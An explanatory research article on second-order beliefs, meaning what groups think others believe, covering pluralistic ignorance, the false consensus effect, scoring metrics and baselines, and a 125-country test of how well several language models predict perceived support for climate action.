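# Can language models predict what different populations believe others believe?

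## Second-order beliefs and how a prediction of them is scored

People form beliefs about what other people believe. For example, a voter has some idea of how many fellow citizens support a tax, and an employee of how colleagues would take a complaint. Social psychologists have studied such beliefs for about a century, usually by asking people for their own view and then for a guess about everyone else's. They often find that the guesses of a whole group are wrong in the same direction. These errors matter because people who think few others share their view tend to keep quiet about it.

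Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. Researchers now use them to predict survey results or to answer surveys in place of people. Most of this work concerns people's own opinions. Predicting what people believe about others' opinions is different because, when people misjudge what others think, a correct prediction has to reproduce their error.

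### The terms

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about an issue, and a second-order belief is what a person thinks other people think. For a group, the first-order belief is the share of members who hold a view (*p*), and the second-order belief is the average of the members' estimates of that share (*s*). *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) measured both in 125 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 others in their country would do so. In Argentina, 62.2% answered yes (*p*), and the average guess was 38.1% (*s*).

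The perception gap is p minus s, which is 24.1 percentage points for Argentina. The gap is positive when the group underestimates how common the view is and negative when it overestimates. Published papers differ on the order of subtraction. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused. They report −12.3 for Brazil, where people guessed too low, and 17.3 for China, where people guessed too high. Calculated as p minus s, those gaps are 12.3 and −17.3.

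Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. The idea goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) retells Katz's early example of white fraternity members at an American university. Most privately had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet most voted to exclude them, and those in favour of admitting them believed they were in the minority. On Miller's account, only a group can be in this state, so one person's wrong guess about the others does not count as pluralistic ignorance.

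In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than others in the same group do. Ross, Greene and House (1977) stressed in *The "False Consensus Effect"* that this claim is relative. A man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few would join him, but he thinks the choice is less odd than other people do.

Social projection is the use of one's own view as evidence of what others think, and it is the usual explanation of the false consensus effect. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005), a meta-analysis, found that people project more onto their own group than onto other groups. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that some projection is reasonable, because one's own opinion is a sample of one and gives some information about what others think. Someone who starts by regarding every level of support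 from 0 to 100% as equally likely should estimate it at two-thirds if they are a supporter themselves and at one-third if they are an opponent. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) therefore looked for projection beyond what such reasoning could justify. Students estimated how many people would agree with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and their errors leaned modestly towards their own answers, even when the experimenters had warned them about the bias and showed them the right figure after every guess.

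All of these terms require specifying two groups, the people who guess and the people they guess about. These are often the same group, but they differ when, for example, Democrats estimate how many Republicans favour a carbon tax. A meta-perception is a cross-group belief about what the other group thinks of one's own, such as how much animosity a Democrat believes Republicans feel towards Democrats (Lees and Cikara, 2024, *Why partisans feel hated*). People also hold second-order beliefs about norms. The wording of the question matters here because it can be about a descriptive norm, which is what people do, or an injunctive norm, which is what people are expected to do.

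### How both errors occur in one group

A group can show both the false consensus effect and pluralistic ignorance. The false consensus effect is a difference between members' estimates of what others believe, whereas pluralistic ignorance is an error in the group's average estimate, and neither determines the other. The two can look like opposites because, if people assume that others resemble them, a majority ought to see itself as a majority, and perhaps as a bigger one than it is.

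In their original study, Ross and colleagues gave 80 Stanford undergraduates a story about a class voting on whether to write term papers individually or in teams of three. Each student guessed how the vote would go and then stated a preference. Sixty-four of the 80, or 80%, preferred individual papers. These students guessed on average that 67% of their peers would agree with them, while the 16 who preferred team papers guessed that 46% would choose individual ones. This 21-point difference is the false consensus effect. Yet both groups guessed far below the true 80%. Weighting the two averages by group size gives an s of about 63 and a perception gap of about 17 points.

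Another of their stories, in which a supermarket asks to use a shopper's filmed remark in a commercial, shows the effect without the shared error. Of the students, 66% would sign the release. Signers guessed that 76% would and refusers guessed 57%, a difference about as large as in the term-paper story. But signers guessed too high and refusers too low, so their errors largely offset each other, and the overall average was about 69%, within 3 points of the truth. A forecaster who knows how strongly people project therefore still knows little about how far the group's average guess will be from the truth.

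The combination also appears outside student samples. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 434 measured perceptions from 81 papers and found that errors are concentrated on one side of the truth and that people's guesses follow their own attitudes. To predict second-order beliefs, a model has to reproduce both the common error and how guesses vary around it between people with different views.

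### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A researcher can ask a language model three different questions about the same issue. The first two are what a group thinks (p) and what the group believes its own members think (s). The third asks for the model's own estimate of how many people hold a view, as one would ask a survey respondent.

For Argentina, the perfect forecast of p is 62.2 and the perfect forecast of s is 38.1. A model that predicted p perfectly and gave the same figure for s would be wrong by the whole perception gap. More accurate information about public opinion does not help a model predict s, and can hurt if the prompt is unclear about which number to give. The fullest prompt in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) guards against this confusion. It gives the model the 62.2%, describes both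 survey questions, and then adds: "You are estimating people's beliefs about others' willingness, not the actual willingness itself."

The model's own estimate of p has the same right answer as a forecast of p, but researchers use the two differently. In a forecast, they use the model as an instrument and care only about how close its answer is to p. When they ask for the model's own estimate, they treat the model as one more guesser and study its bias, such as whether the estimate moves with the opinion the model has just expressed. For example, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated discussions in groups of AI agents where 80% of the members privately opposed a policy but tended to conform in conversation. When asked afterwards what percentage of members privately opposed it, dissenting agents built on GPT-4o-mini estimated 66% on average, and those built on GPT-4o estimated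 49%.

The agents' errors look very much like human pluralistic ignorance, but they do not show that such a model would predict the human kind. The errors came from what the agents had seen in their own conversation, and the study compared their guesses with the true share among the agents, not with human guesses. A model could underestimate support for a policy by 25 points because its training text over-represents opponents, and the public could underestimate it by 25 points for unrelated reasons. The two estimates would match on that issue but differ on the next.

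There are also two ways to get a prediction of s from a model. One is to ask directly for the group's average guess. The other is to simulate respondents by giving the model a description of a person, asking it to answer the survey as that person would, repeating this for many descriptions and averaging the results. The instruction to each simulated respondent looks just like a request for the model's own estimate with a persona attached, so if the persona has little effect, the researcher will get the model's own estimate.

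### Why theory-of-mind tests do not settle the matter

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind, and many researchers have tested language models for it. The classic test is the false-belief task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model must say what the character believes is inside. GPT-4 solved about as many such tasks as six-year-old children. GPT-3.5 often passed the standard version but then failed when the experimenter made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. Harder tests nest one belief inside another, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Siy, Keeling and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 performed at adult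 level on these tests overall, and above it at the sixth level of nesting.

Later work gives reasons to doubt those scores. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) points out that a question with four nested beliefs can have a one-step answer. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched each other watch the cake being moved, that single event is enough to answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" On new questions in which every added layer depends on a different event, the average accuracy of four recent models fell from 73.5% with one belief to 20.0% with four. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, dropped from 92.0% to 32.5%. People also did badly, though they could not reread the stories. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) replaced stories with a game in which two copies of a model, each given a profession to play, must pick the same word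 from a list without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost every time. Most of the 14 models picked the best word together in only 20 to 30% of games, and a frequent mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced how language models produce answers to false-belief questions, mainly in one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, a general operation that is useful for reasoning about minds but not specific to it. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

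A model that passed every one of these tests would still not have shown that it can predict a population's average estimate. A story test contains everything needed for the answer, so the reader can deduce it by tracking who saw what. The same tracking can't show that Argentines guess 38% on average rather than 50%. That number has to be estimated rather than deduced, and it depends on how common the view is, which opinions people meet in conversation and in the news, how strongly they project their own views onto others, and how they use a percentage scale. Predicting it doesn't require theory of mind either, since a straight line fitted to survey data can predict s from p, sometimes rather well.

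### The measures

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and survey result, ignoring direction. If a model is 10 points too high in one country and 10 too low in another, its mean absolute error is 10. Its mean signed error is zero, which hides the misses but correctly shows that the model does not overestimate or underestimate on average. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, which compares Korean and American estimates, therefore reports both.

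Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values in a straight-line pattern. It does not depend on the predictions' overall level or how widely they spread. Krueger and Clement give an example with four film actors, liked by 70%, 70%, 30% and 30% of movie-goers. One rater guesses 80, 80, 80 and 20, and another guesses 60, 60, 60 and 40. Both sets of guesses correlate 0.58 with the truth, although the first is off by 20 points on average and the second by 15. If every prediction is the same number, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

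Both measures usually take group averages as input, which can hide how individual guesses are distributed. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, found that individual guesses clustered around 25% and around 50%, with averages in between. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along the scale from 0 to 100, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of sand moved times how far it moves. If half of a population guesses 20 and half guesses 60, while every simulated respondent guesses 40, both averages are 40, but the Wasserstein distance is 20 because all the sand has to move 20 points.

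Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, or between an average and a fixed value, divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, actual support for a carbon tax was 67% and the average guess was 36.6%. This gap of 30.4 points corresponds to a *d* of 1.27, which implies that individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Psychologists like the measure because it allows comparison between scales, but it can mislead in studies of language models. If simulated respondents produced the same 30-point gap but their guesses varied only a third as much as people's, *d* would triple, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the gap.

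Survey results also contain error. With 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 24 points, chance can move the average guess by up to about 1.5 points either way, so a smaller miss in a single country isn't evidence that the prediction was wrong. How researchers handle missing answers can matter more. When Andre and colleagues drop everyone who skipped either of the two questions, the worldwide perception gap grows from 26 to 29 points.

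### Three districts

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. In three districts, 70%, 60% and 50% of residents support a new tram line. Residents guess, on average, that 45%, 40% and 35% support it, so the perception gaps are 25, 20 and 15 points. Three very simple "models" predict these guesses.

| | District A | District B | District C | Mean absolute error | Correlation with true s | Correlation of predicted with true gaps |
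|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True p | 70 | 60 | 50 | | | |
| True s | 45 | 40 | 35 | | | |
| Copies p | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 1 | undefined |
| Always answers 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 3.3 | undefined | 1 |
| Subtracts 20 from p | 50 | 40 | 30 | 3.3 | 1 | undefined |

Using p as the prediction gives a perfect correlation with the residents' guesses, but it is off by 20 points because it leaves out their error. Predicting 40 for every district is off by only 3.3 points, but it shows no differences between districts. This is the extreme case of compression, in which predicted differences between groups are smaller than the measured ones.

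The gap column is the one most likely to mislead. A predicted gap is p minus the predicted s. If the true p is used, the constant model's gaps are 30, 20 and 10, which correlate perfectly with the true gaps of 25, 20 and 15. This correlation comes entirely from p, which is on both sides of the comparison, so a model that answered 0 or 90 everywhere would do just as well. Mean absolute error avoids this problem, but scoring the gap instead of s then adds nothing, because the two absolute errors are equal when the true p is supplied. If a model has to predict p as well, its two errors can cancel. In district A, for example, predicting 60 for p and 35 for s gives the correct gap of 25, even though each prediction is off by 10 points.

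Subtracting 20 from p gives the same average error as the constant and orders the districts correctly, but it makes the gap 20 in every district. It therefore can't help someone decide which district most needs to hear how popular the tram is, which is why they might want the prediction.

Real data show much the same pattern. In the country averages that Andre and colleagues published, copying p gives a correlation of 0.73 with s and an average error of about 29 points. Answering 41% for all 125 countries gives an average error of about 5.4 points, and the gaps between that answer and the true p correlate at about 0.82 with the measured gaps. A language model with a gap correlation of 0.8 and an average error of 5 points on these data might have learned a lot about national differences in perception, or only that people everywhere guess around 40%.

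Level, ranking and gap therefore need separate scores, each compared with a simple baseline. A constant prediction is the natural baseline for level and, when p is supplied, for gaps. For ranking, it is p itself. The hardest simple baseline to beat is a straight line that predicts s from p. In the three districts, half of p plus 10 gives 45, 40 and 35, with no error. Choosing the constant 40, or the 10 in this line, requires looking at survey guesses, which gives these baselines an unfair advantage. To remove it, the researcher should fit them on some groups and test them on others, as Powdthavee and Geiger did with their statistical models by holding back a fifth of the countries. A language model given only a country's name has had no such fitting, so it may be useful even if it only matches the baseline's score.

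## What surveys show about people's errors about each other

### How strongly people project

In the term-paper and supermarket stories, students said what they would do in an imagined situation, but people might guess differently after a real decision. Ross and colleagues therefore asked 80 students, who had volunteered for a study of communication, to walk around the Stanford campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. They could refuse and still receive credit, and 60% agreed. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%. Another 104 students only read about the request, and their guesses were almost the same, at 61% among those who said they would agree and 30% among those who said they would refuse.

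Half of the 80 students were offered a board reading "Eat at Joe's" and half were offered one reading "Repent". For the Joe's board, 70% agreed, and the two sides' guesses differed by 18 points. The 40 students' average guess was about 56%, a perception gap of 14 points. For the "Repent" board, 50% agreed and the two sides' guesses differed by 40 points, but the perception gap was only about 7 points. Forty students per board is too few to trust the exact figures, but as in the two stories, the strength of the false consensus effect did not predict the size of the shared error.

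Projection also varies with the subject. Ross and colleagues gave a further 80 students a questionnaire about their traits, habits and expectations. On 32 of 34 usable items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did. The difference averaged about 3 points for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television, but was far larger for political expectations. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade guessed that 63% of college students expected this, and the other students guessed 35%. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, summarises a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues that pooled 115 tests and found a moderate effect overall. The effect's size depended on how many choices people had to make and whether they estimated consensus before or after choosing. A simulation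 that added the same amount of projection to every question would therefore get many of them wrong.

Krueger and Clement tried to remove the effect with a warning and feedback. For each of the 40 personality statements in their experiment, students who agreed with the statement gave higher estimates of agreement among others than students who disagreed. The warning and feedback together reduced the average difference only from 13 points to 9, a reduction that chance could explain. Feedback did reduce the average error, from about 22 points to 18 or 19, because students learned to give less extreme estimates.

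They also tested whether students would rely less on their own answers after learning someone else's. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", estimated how many people would agree, and then saw the answer of someone whom the computer had supposedly picked at random. When they estimated again, their own answer still shifted the estimate by 21 points, while the stranger's answer shifted it by less than 10. Yet the students knew that other people project, since they expected a stranger who agreed with the statement to give a much higher estimate than one who disagreed.

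### Dawes's defence of projection

Dawes thought psychologists had misread such results. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) compares two people who each draw one chip from a bag of unknown contents. If one draws blue and the other red, they should give different estimates of the share of blue chips. Someone who insists that a single chip should change nothing must say the same about the next chip, and so could learn nothing from 100,000 chips. By the same reasoning, a person's own answer should change their estimate of how others answer, and Dawes sees no reason to treat it as less informative than a stranger's.

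Errors that lean towards people's own answers don't prove bias either. If a researcher estimates the average weight of students from five of them, and those five are heavy, the estimate will be too high. The error always leans towards the sample, even when the method is sound. Dawes gives an example in which three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One says yes only to the first, and the other two say yes only to the second. If each person estimates that 5/9 of the group gave the same answer as they did and 4/9 gave the other, the mean squared error is 2/81. If everyone estimates one half, it is 1/36, which is slightly worse.

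When students in Oregon predicted how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire, they tended to be right when they expected the majority to share their own answer, but did no better than chance when they expected it to differ. Similarly, in Krueger and Clement's data, students' estimates correlated only 0.07 with actual agreement. The correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers, so what little accuracy there was came from projecting those answers onto others.

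The disagreement is therefore about how much weight people should give their own answer when they know other things too. Dawes's estimate of two-thirds, for a supporter who knows only their own answer, is one case of a general formula. From the same starting point, if *k* out of *n* sampled people agree, the best estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 20 out of 20 give 21/22, or about 95%. Changing any one of those 20 answers moves the estimate by less than 5 points. Krueger and Clement had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagine meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. At the start, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates of agreement 20 points higher than students who would have refused. After the students imagined meeting 20 people who had all agreed, the difference was still 15 points.

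Another 97 students did the same task with coloured chips. After one blue chip, three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50%. People who ignore a single chip but rely heavily on their own opinion are probably not carrying out Dawes's calculation, even when they reach the same answer. Dawes accepts that giving too much weight to one's own response, particularly compared with another person's, would be a truly false consensus. His argument therefore justifies some projection, but not the amount that people show when they have better information.

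Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion*, surveyed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and compared their estimates of public opinion with those of ordinary citizens. A politician who shares the majority's view usually gets public opinion right by projecting, while one who doesn't gets it wrong. In an invented example, a politician agrees with voters on 75 of 100 issues and assumes agreement on 80. The politician is wrong on 20 of the 80 issues where they assume agreement and on 15 of the 20 where they assume disagreement. This may explain an experiment by Pereira, in which politicians who learned about projection did less of it but became no more accurate.

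### Errors that a whole group shares

Drinking on American campuses is the best-known case of pluralistic ignorance after Katz's fraternities. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) explains that most students believe their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. Students make this mistake even about their friends. Over one semester, male students shifted their own attitudes towards the norm they wrongly imagined, while female students did not. When a second-order belief changes first-order beliefs in this way, the error can become partly true.

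Students also overestimate how much others drink. *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, a campus news report, describes research with more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities. In most cases the true norm was far lower than students thought, at some colleges by three drinks or more.

The climate surveys show errors in the other direction: people underestimate how common a view is when most of them hold it. Across all the countries that Andre and colleagues surveyed, 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, while the average guess was 43%. Sparkman and colleagues found a slightly larger gap for a carbon tax in the United States. In both cases, the average guess was that only a minority held the view.

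People make smaller errors about what others believe causes climate change. In the 11-country survey in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, 3,653 people estimated how their compatriots divide among five categories: those who think climate change is mainly human-caused, partly human-caused, not human-caused or not happening, and those who don't know. People in every country underestimated the combined share in the two human-caused categories, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, but their average guesses were still well above half. The true shares were 71% in Indonesia and 88% in Brazil, which implies average guesses of about 64% and 67%. The countries' true shares therefore differed by 17 points but the guesses by less than 4, so a language model that predicted the guesses accurately would give nearly the same figure for both countries.

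The average guess can be too low even when most people do not underestimate. In Indonesia, only 47.6% of respondents guessed too low, compared with 69.6% in Germany. Brazilians who themselves believed in human-caused climate change also guessed too low, by 14.5 points, so the Brazilian error can't be due only to sceptics projecting their own views onto others.

Some shared errors are small. Fornaro (2025), in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, asked 1,536 American adults in February 2023 whether they supported access to abortion in seven circumstances, and how they thought Americans in general felt. People underestimated support in most of the circumstances. For an unmarried woman, actual support averaged 0.11 on a scale from −3 to 3, and perceived support averaged −0.07. People on average slightly favoured access but thought Americans in general slightly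 opposed it, a difference of only about 3% of the scale's length.

People who called themselves "pro-life" made the largest errors in Fornaro's survey. Both they and people who called themselves "pro-choice" knew that their own views were more extreme than the average American's. Someone can know that their view isn't typical and still project it onto others, by placing the average too close to their own position.

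Partisans' beliefs about their opponents are harder to explain by projection, because people project less onto groups they don't belong to. Research that Fornaro reviews found that Americans overestimate political polarisation but can correctly predict how people vote from their demographics. Both findings can be true if people know which way each group leans but exaggerate how far. A model could use general political knowledge to reproduce people's ranking of the groups and still miss the exaggeration.

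### Rival explanations

Projection can be written as a formula. If people who hold a view guess *a* on average and everyone else guesses *b*, the group's average guess is *s* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*), where *p* is the fraction who hold the view. Dawes's ideal guessers, with *a* at 67 and *b* at 33, would average 37% for a view that 10% hold and 63% for a view that 90% hold. If everyone instead assumed that all others agreed with them, *a* would be 100, *b* would be 0, and the group's average would be exactly right. Projection therefore creates a shared error only when it is incomplete, and the error depends on what people assume apart from their own answer.

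A different explanation is that people infer private views from public behaviour, which gives too much weight to whoever is most visible. If so, the error could go in either direction, depending on which side is more visible. In *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, one researcher attributes the campus error to visibility, saying that students judge by the few drinkers they notice most. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* makes a similar argument about vocal climate sceptics, who might face less punishment for speaking out in countries with looser social norms. In its reanalysis of Andre and colleagues' data for 55 countries, people in looser cultures underestimated others' willingness to contribute by slightly more than people in tighter ones. This is weak support, because countries with looser norms differ from the others in many ways and the analysis didn't measure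 how often sceptics speak out.

People may also generalise from their friends, relatives and colleagues. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 Americans about ten characteristics, such as smoking and belief in God, and had them estimate how common each was in their social circle and in the country. Differences between groups in their estimates for their social circles correlated strongly (0.89) with differences in their estimates for the country. If smokers know more smokers than non-smokers do, they will think smoking is more common even without projecting their own habit onto others. But people might also project onto their friends, so the correlation can't show which estimate came from which. An experiment by Luzsa and Mayr, described by Zubrod and colleagues, is better evidence of causation. People who saw news feeds full of posts they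 agreed with then overestimated public support for their own views.

False consensus effects can occur even when social circles don't form closed camps. Cooper, Fahey and Jones (2025), in *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, found significant false consensus effects among 476 people in the UK, but participants' perceptions of public opinion did not fall into distinct clusters. If social circles are on average a fair sample of the population, people's errors should cancel out in the group's average. Galesic and colleagues add imperfect memory to explain why a group can still share an error. When people estimate how many others smoke, they try to recall the smokers they know, forget some, and guess too low.

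The last explanation is that people tend to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, whether or not the proportions concern opinions. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* cites work by Landy and colleagues in 2018 for this result. This tendency could explain why the public underestimates agreement among climate scientists. At least 97% of the scientific literature accepts that human activity is changing the climate, but average estimates in six European countries ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Projection and social circles can't easily explain this error, because most respondents are not climate scientists and know few of them, but vocal sceptics might.

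The table shows what each explanation implies for the group's average guess. The strengths are invented, and only the patterns matter.

| Explanation and assumed strength | 10% hold the view | 50% hold the view | 90% hold the view | Do holders guess higher than others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection: holders guess 67, others 33 | 37 | 50 | 63 | Yes |
| Public behaviour: holders speak up a third as often as others | 4 | 25 | 75 | No |
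| Public behaviour: holders speak up three times as often | 25 | 75 | 96 | No |
| Social circles: fair on average, perfect memory | 10 | 50 | 90 | Yes |
| Social circles: people forget a fifth of the holders they know | 8 | 40 | 72 | Yes |
| Pull to the middle: halfway towards 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 | No |

Projection and the pull toward the middle produce similar average guesses, so researchers need to ask people for their own views too in order to distinguish them. If people on both sides of an issue make the same guess about others, the pull toward the middle is the better explanation. If their guesses differ, they are either projecting their own views or basing their guesses on different social circles.

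A view that half the population holds is the most useful test, because only some of the explanations imply any shared error there. The climate-action result is almost as informative. For a view that 69% hold, the projection row would give an average guess of about 56%, and the pull to the middle about 60%. Neither could bring the average below 50%, let alone to 43%, unless people started from a lower expectation. Perhaps they do, since the action means giving up income and many people may assume that others are selfish. If supporters spoke up a third as often as others, people would guess 43%, which matches the result, but almost any result could be matched by choosing a different fraction. This explanation would be more convincing if someone measured how often supporters speak and correctly predicted the guess from that.

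China is the hardest case. In the data behind *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, 23% of Chinese people said that climate change is mainly human-caused and 64% that it is partly so. Respondents guessed about 40% and 35%, reversing the order of the two shares. A pull towards a common middle value can bring two estimates closer together, but it can't reverse their order. Official messages or news coverage that stress human responsibility could do so, although the survey did not test this. To predict the reversal, a model would need information about what people in China hear, as well as what they think.

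### How reliable the survey figures are

A predicted second-order belief can only be as good as the survey used to check it, and the form of the question can change the answer considerably. Galesic and colleagues asked some people for the percentage with a characteristic, some for the percentage without it, and some for both. When the characteristic was lacking money for food, the false consensus effect reversed in some comparisons. People who had lacked money for food thought the problem was rarer than other people did when the question asked only how many lacked it, but more common when it asked how many did not.

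Imperfect memory would make people's estimates depend on which group a question mentions. Suppose that 69% of a person's acquaintances support a policy, and the person recalls only four-fifths of whichever group they are asked about. Asked about supporters, they will say 55%. Asked about opponents, they will say 25%, which implies 75% support, 20 points higher than their first answer. Andre and colleagues asked only about people who would contribute, whereas *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* used five categories that had to add up to 100%. Part of the difference between the two studies' perception gaps could therefore come from the questions, so researchers should give a model the exact wording before scoring its prediction.

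*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found that a general version of a question produced a larger false consensus effect than a specific one, because it left more room for interpretation. People who made different choices had understood the options differently. Someone who hears "Italian films" and thinks of masterpieces will expect more people to like them than someone who thinks of dubbed comedies, even if both are right about other people's taste.

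The share treated as true also has to match the group and time of the guesses. Fornaro compared perceptions with opinions from the same survey. The 11-country study compared guesses from September and October 2022 with opinions YouGov measured in July and August 2020, so any change in opinion in between would count as misperception. Its researchers planned the samples to detect gaps of 5 points and considered smaller gaps unlikely to matter in practice. The true shares had margins of error of up to about 3 points. The 1.2-point gap they found in Canada for "mainly human-caused" is therefore too small to be a meaningful target for a model.

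In some countries, the samples were far more educated than the population. About 82% of the Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 12% of Indians aged 25 or over, and the figures for Brazil were about 56% and 17%. The researchers weighted the samples so that respondents' own climate beliefs matched the YouGov results, but this does not correct for education. If graduates perceive their country differently from other people, a model that correctly predicted the average Indian's guess would be scored as wrong.

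It is also unclear whether people try to be accurate. Respondents in the 11-country survey received the panel's usual reward however good their guesses were. Sevenans and colleagues raise the possibility that some people deliberately overstate support for their side, but could not test it. Their comparison of politicians with citizens suggests that stronger motivation would not solve the problem. Politicians depend on public opinion for their jobs, yet in three of the four countries they were no better than citizens at avoiding mistaken projection. The comparison is a poor substitute for paying respondents for accuracy, though, because being on the losing side is also more uncomfortable for politicians, which may encourage wishful estimates.

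Finally, both first- and second-order beliefs change over time. In a 2013 Australian study, around 40% of people attributed climate change to natural causes. By 2020, YouGov found that only a small minority in Australia and elsewhere held such views. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Americans immediately saw the public as more supportive of abortion access than before, according to a study that Fornaro cites. A model trained mostly on older text could accurately reproduce the earlier perception and still fail to match a survey taken after the ruling.

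## A direct test: perceived support for climate action in 125 countries

In January 2026, Powdthavee and Geiger published a test of whether language models can predict second-order beliefs across countries. They used the survey by Andre and colleagues, in which people in all 125 countries underestimated the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. For each country, a model had to predict the average guess of that share.

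The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick between November 2025 and January 2026. Far stronger models now exist, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The difficulties in interpreting these scores also apply to newer models.

### What the models received

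The researchers asked about every country using prompts with eight levels of information. The first level gave only the country's name. The next three introduced demographic facts (average age, education and religiosity), economic facts (income per person, inequality and human development) and average temperature. The fifth introduced actual willingness to contribute (p). The sixth and seventh combined the background facts without p, and the eighth gave everything. For Argentina, the fullest prompt included the average temperature (15.3°C) and the share of people who call religion important in their daily life (52.3%). It also gave the share who would contribute 1% of their income and the additional share who would contribute a smaller amount (14.3%).

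The prompt then described both survey questions, in slightly different words from the originals. According to *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, interviewers told people that they were asking 100 others in the country the same questions, and asked how many of those 100 would contribute. The prompt described this as a question about how many respondents in the country would contribute, with answers from 0 to 100%. This difference in wording is small and probably explains little of the models' errors.

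The models had to reply with a single number and no explanation, so any account of how they arrived at it rests on how the number changed when the researchers changed the prompt.

### Errors and predicted gaps

| Model | Training data up to | Average error with all information (points) | Average predicted gap (true: 28.7 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 4.6 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 7.0 | 24 |
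| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 13.2 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 14.8 | 14 |

The true average gap here is 28.7 points because every country counts equally, whereas the worldwide figure of 26 gives more weight to populous countries.

Claude did about as well as an ordinary regression, which had an average error of 4.8 points. The regression multiplies each fact about a country by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers set the weights using guesses from the roughly one hundred countries they had not held back for testing, while Claude's prompt contained no guesses from any country.

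GPT and Gemini predicted gaps between actual and perceived willingness that were only about half as large as the real ones. On average, their answers were too high by almost as much as the average size of their errors, so they must have overestimated perceived willingness nearly everywhere. Their answers stayed too close to the figure for actual willingness, even though the prompt noted that the question was about beliefs. This made people look better informed about each other than they are.

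Given only a country's name, the four models had average errors of 7.6 to 13.0 points. Given all the information, GPT and Gemini did worse than the worst model did with the name alone. They also did worse than answering 50% for every country, which would give an average error of about 10 points.

### What the correlation of 0.77 measures

Powdthavee and Geiger also report a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's predicted perception gaps and the actual gaps. This is weak evidence that Claude can distinguish between countries, because both gaps include p. As in the three-district example, p can produce a high correlation by itself.

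The simplest baseline predicts the survey's published world average, 43%, for every country. Powdthavee and Geiger do not report its scores. They compare with the ordinary regression and with Lasso, a version that drops facts that add little. The supplement to *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* gives the national averages needed to calculate the baseline's scores.

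| Prediction | Average error (points) | Correlation of predicted with true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, all information | 4.6 | 0.77 |
| Llama, all information | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| 43% for every country | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| 41% for every country | 5.4 | 0.82 |
| 11 plus 0.43 times p | 4.0 | 0.82 |

The last three rows have the same correlation because their predictions all equal a fixed number plus a fixed fraction of p, with the fraction less than one. The predicted gap then rises in a straight line with p, so every such rule gets 0.82. Claude's correlation is slightly lower, at 0.77, so any useful information its answers contained about particular countries did not make up for the noise they added.

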